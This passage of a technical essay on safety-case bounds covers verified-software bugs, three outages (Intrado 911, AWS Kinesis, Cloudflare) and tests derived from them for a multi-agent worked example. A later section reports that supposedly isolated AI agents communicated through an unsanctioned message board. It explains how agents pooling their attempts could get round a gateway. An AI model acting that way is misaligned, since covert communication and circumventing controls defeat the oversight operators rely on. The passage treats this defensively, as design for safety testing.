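Verification tools can also run out of resources. If IronFleet's prover crashed, for example for lack of memory, the build tool did not detect the crash message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. Before citing a run that found no violations, the operator should therefore confirm that the checker reports a failure when given a claim known to be false.

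Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses V8 because nothing in the interface between the verified and unverified code mentions stack memory. They suggest measuring how much memory verified components use and comparing it with what engineers expect.

### Later studies of verified software

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified code. Nine were in unverified code, including an integer overflow that caused a nonce to repeat. A nonce is a number that an encryption program must not use twice with the same key. A counter that supplies nonces can return to zero after passing its largest value and repeat them. The libraries' developer replied in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company disputes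 this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

A theorem can include a resource bound. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original if the original is smaller than 1 gigabyte. An AI agent then tested the program with about 106 million inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code.

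It did find one in the runtime, the software that every program written in Lean relies on. The runtime added 24 bytes to each requested amount of memory. For a request close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, the sum exceeded the largest number the machine could store and wrapped round to about 23, so the runtime reserved only that many bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. A file of only 156 bytes could trigger this, because the unverified part of the program that opens archives accepted whatever size the file declared. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)* (2026), the runtime now reports an out-of-memory error instead.

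Even a proof checker can have an unnoticed size limit. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, mention a former bug in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, that made it possible to prove a false statement by using a type with more than 255 constructors, or basic forms. They consider it highly unlikely that compiler developers would exploit such a bug by accident, so it is a small concern for the operator compared with the limits of the queue and the buffer.

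*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) tested how well bounded model checking finds known memory defects in operating systems for small devices. The method found 74% of them and 19 new ones. Five defects appeared only after the researchers raised the bounds, and four of those involved copying text into a fixed-size buffer. A bound that keeps a search manageable can therefore hide the overflows an engineer is looking for. The checker missed ten other defects because it ran out of memory.

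### How to read the three outages

The bounds, defeaters and missing evidence given for the following outages are reconstructions made with hindsight. The companies and the regulator that reported the outages did not describe them as failures of a safety case.

Each outage proved its bound false, so the outage is a rebutting defeater. But an engineer who had doubted the bound a day earlier could have challenged the claim, the evidence or the inference between them, and the best one to challenge differs from case to case.

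### A call counter reaches its maximum, April 2014

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, a call-routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped sending emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven US states. The FCC's report, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), estimates that more than 11 million people were at risk of not reaching help for up to six hours. More than 6,600 calls failed, but apparently nobody died as a result.

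The centre belonged to Intrado, a company that routes emergency calls for telephone carriers. Its software assigned a record number to each call bound for an older type of telephone line, up to a maximum set by its developers. When the counter reached the maximum, the software stopped assigning lines, so these calls did not get through. IEEE Spectrum cites a press report that the maximum was 40 million. An official of the regulator called the maximum "arbitrary", according to Urgent Communications' *Multistate 911 outage could lead to changes in emergency-calling regulations, operations*.

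A safety case could have stated the bound as "The Englewood call counter never reaches its maximum while the centre is in service." A rebutting defeater was available from the start: "The counter only goes up, so it will reach any maximum eventually." Unlike A1, which limits how many instances run at once, this bound limits the total number of calls since the counter started. Every successful call brings the failure closer, so months without a fault are no reason for confidence in such a bound.

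A simple calculation could have exposed the problem. At a hypothetical rate of 50,000 calls a day, a counter with a maximum of 40 million would reach it in 800 days. A load test that started the counter at zero would have missed the fault, but one that started it just below the maximum would have revealed the fault within a few calls.

The monitoring was inadequate too. The first alarms came an hour after the failure, and the system classed them as low-level. Staff overlooked the several thousand minor alarms it issued and also spent time on an unrelated outage in Oregon. A second centre in Miami could have taken the calls immediately, but the fault did not trigger an automatic switch, and staff moved the traffic by hand at about 6 a.m.

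Intrado later raised the maximum at both centres, began checking the counter every week, and added an alarm based on the share of calls that succeed. That alarm should detect a centre that stops processing calls, even for a reason nobody has foreseen. The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage, and two companies agreed to pay fines of $16 million and $1.4 million.

The operator in the worked example could easily build a similar counter. A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion values. If all eight instances take their record numbers from one such counter, at a combined 400 records a second, it runs out after 124 days, even if the buffer has never held more than a few hundred records.

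### Added servers exceed a thread limit, November 2020

Amazon Kinesis is a cloud service that processes streams of data. A front-end fleet of many thousands of servers receives requests and routes them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains that each front-end server created operating-system threads, which are separate lines of work within a program, to communicate with every other server in the fleet.

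Suppose a fleet has N servers, each using k threads for every other server and h threads for its remaining work. If the operating system allows T threads, the fleet works only if

k(N − 1) + h ≤ T

Adding one server adds k threads to every existing server. With invented values of k = 1, h = 500 and T = 10,000, the fleet can have at most 9,501 servers, and adding one more would put every server over the limit.

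On 25 November 2020, AWS finished adding a relatively small number of servers to a fleet at 3:47 a.m. Existing servers could take up to an hour to detect new ones, and the first alarms came at 5:15. The additions had pushed every server past its thread limit, so the servers could not complete the map they used to route requests. Engineers suspected the new servers early and began removing them, but they also suspected a memory shortage and did not confirm the cause until 9:39. They had to restart the whole fleet, at a few hundred servers an hour, and the service returned to normal at 10:23 p.m., about 17 hours after the first alarm.

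The reconstructed bound is that no front-end server ever needs more threads than its operating system allows. Measurements from the day before would have supported it, but an undermining defeater would have been that they came from a smaller fleet. Engineers could have exposed the problem by recalculating the number of threads before adding servers, or by testing a small fleet with a deliberately low thread limit and waiting long enough for the servers to discover each other.

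An operator who adds capacity can break a bound that nobody associates with capacity. For example, if each agent keeps a connection to every other agent, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the number of connections from 28 to 120. Removing the added servers did not end the outage. Similarly, stopping a ninth instance may leave behind a wrong entry in the approval table.

The outage also filled buffers in other services. Amazon Cognito, which handles logins, stored data locally when Kinesis was unavailable. During the long outage, a hidden bug made its web servers wait on the full buffers, and users could not log in. AWS Lambda, which runs customers' programs, buffered measurements until its machines ran short of memory. Both services' buffers were meant for short interruptions. If the operator's log store stopped for 17 hours, eight agents would write about 24 million records, far more than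 a buffer of 10,000 could hold, so the operator would need to pause the agents.

Amazon's monitoring service also relied on Kinesis, so many alarms switched to an "insufficient data" state. The operator should check that a failed log store can't also disable the alarm for A3.

AWS responded by moving to fewer, larger servers, adding alarms on the number of threads, and planning to divide the front-end fleet into separate cells that stay within a tested range. Cells limit how far a failure spreads, but other services may still depend on a single cell. In July 2024, one degraded cell that AWS used internally caused errors and delays in several services for about seven hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*.

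### A file exceeds a maximum of 200, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request on how likely it is to come from an automated program. The scoring model reads a file of features, the traits it uses to score requests. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database to read, because its author had assumed that only one would be visible. After the change, the query also returned columns from a second database, so the file contained duplicates and exceeded 200 features. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to machines across its network.

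The new version of the traffic software crashed, so users saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked automated traffic also blocked real visitors. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

The reconstructed bound is "The feature file never contains more than 200 features." The margin seemed ample because the file had 60 features, and that number would have to more than triple to exceed the bound. An undercutting defeater would have been "The file is small today only because the query sees one database." The count of 60 was accurate, but it did not show that the file would stay small after a change elsewhere.

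Testing each version of the software with a file of 201 features would have shown what it did above the limit. Running the query under the new permissions and counting the rows would have shown, before any machine received the file, that it was too large. In contract terms, the scoring software assumed at most 200 features, but the query did not guarantee that limit.

The new version enforced the limit when it rejected the file, but its overflow policy failed. A similar test of the operator's review queue could show that the queue never holds a 65th request, even if rejecting that request crashes the gateway. The gateway should also avoid substituting a default value, as the old version did with its score. If it can't read an approval, it should treat the approval as missing and hold the action.

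Cloudflare's planned changes included checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and reviewing how each part of its traffic software handles errors. The operator could apply the same checks to its settings, so that a file listing nine agents doesn't reach a gateway whose approval table has eight rows.

### Limits on each instance and limits on the group

A safety case for several agents may rely on limits for each agent and on the assumption that the agents can't communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

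A bound on each instance does not bound what the group can achieve unless the instances are isolated from one another. Suppose a test shows that an agent cannot find a way round the gateway in 100 attempts, and the operator stops each agent after 100. Eight isolated agents would each have to start from nothing, but eight agents that share their results could make 800 attempts as a group, and the test provides no evidence about 800 attempts. If later agents can read what earlier ones wrote, even a limit of eight agents at a time does not limit the group's total number of attempts.

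Adding up the agents' individual limits still works for quantities that the infrastructure counts. Eight agents that can each send 10 review requests a minute can send at most 80 a minute together, whether or not they communicate. For a claim about what agents can achieve, the operator should either add a side-claim that no instance can pass information to another or test the agents as a group. A test of isolation should cover everything the agents share. In the worked example this includes the permanent log, where agents could leave each other messages if they could read it.

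### What case reports cannot show

People don't publish incident reports when a bound holds, for example when an engineer resets a counter in time or a file has 150 features. There is also no record of how many systems had similar limits, or how long they had them. The operator therefore can't calculate a failure rate from the three outages or use them to estimate how likely A1 is to fail.

Many failures also go unreported. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers. The FCC generally requires a report when an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and may affect 900,000 user-minutes (30,000 users for 30 minutes, for example). A ninth agent that ran for five seconds and did no harm would fall far below both thresholds. Published cases therefore overrepresent severe failures and make a breach look more harmful than it usually is.

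Fonseca and colleagues' figures have a similar limitation. They classed three of the 11 shim-layer bugs they found in three prototypes as resource-limit bugs, but that proportion doesn't measure how likely a verified system is to exceed a limit.

The accounts may also be incomplete or wrong. AWS and Cloudflare investigated themselves. The carriers and call centres that the FCC interviewed disagreed about whether anyone had warned the call centres. Early reports counted about 4,300 failed emergency calls, which Intrado later corrected to more than 6,600. Even careful investigators work after the event, when the cause looks more obvious than it did to the engineers at the time.

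A single case can still disprove a general claim. Cloudflare's outage is enough to refute "a system is safe if it enforces its limits", just as one counterexample refutes a theorem. A proof, by contrast, can establish that no counterexample exists within its model, and repeated tests can put an upper limit on a failure rate under stated conditions. Case reports can do neither, but they can reveal conditions that the model or the tests left out. The operator can then turn those conditions into tests:

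| Incident | Test in the worked example | Result that supports the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call counter | Start the record counter 100 below its maximum | The writers stop or move safely to a new range, and no number repeats |
| Kinesis threads | Lower the gateway's connection limit, then start agents until they reach it | The gateway refuses the extra agent and keeps working |
| Cloudflare feature file | Send the gateway a settings file with nine agents | The gateway rejects the file and keeps the previous one |
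| Communicating agents | Have one agent leave a message in every shared place | No other agent can read it |

The safety case should cite the results of these tests as evidence for its bounds. It can cite the outages as the source of the doubts, but they are not evidence that the operator's own system has or lacks the same faults.
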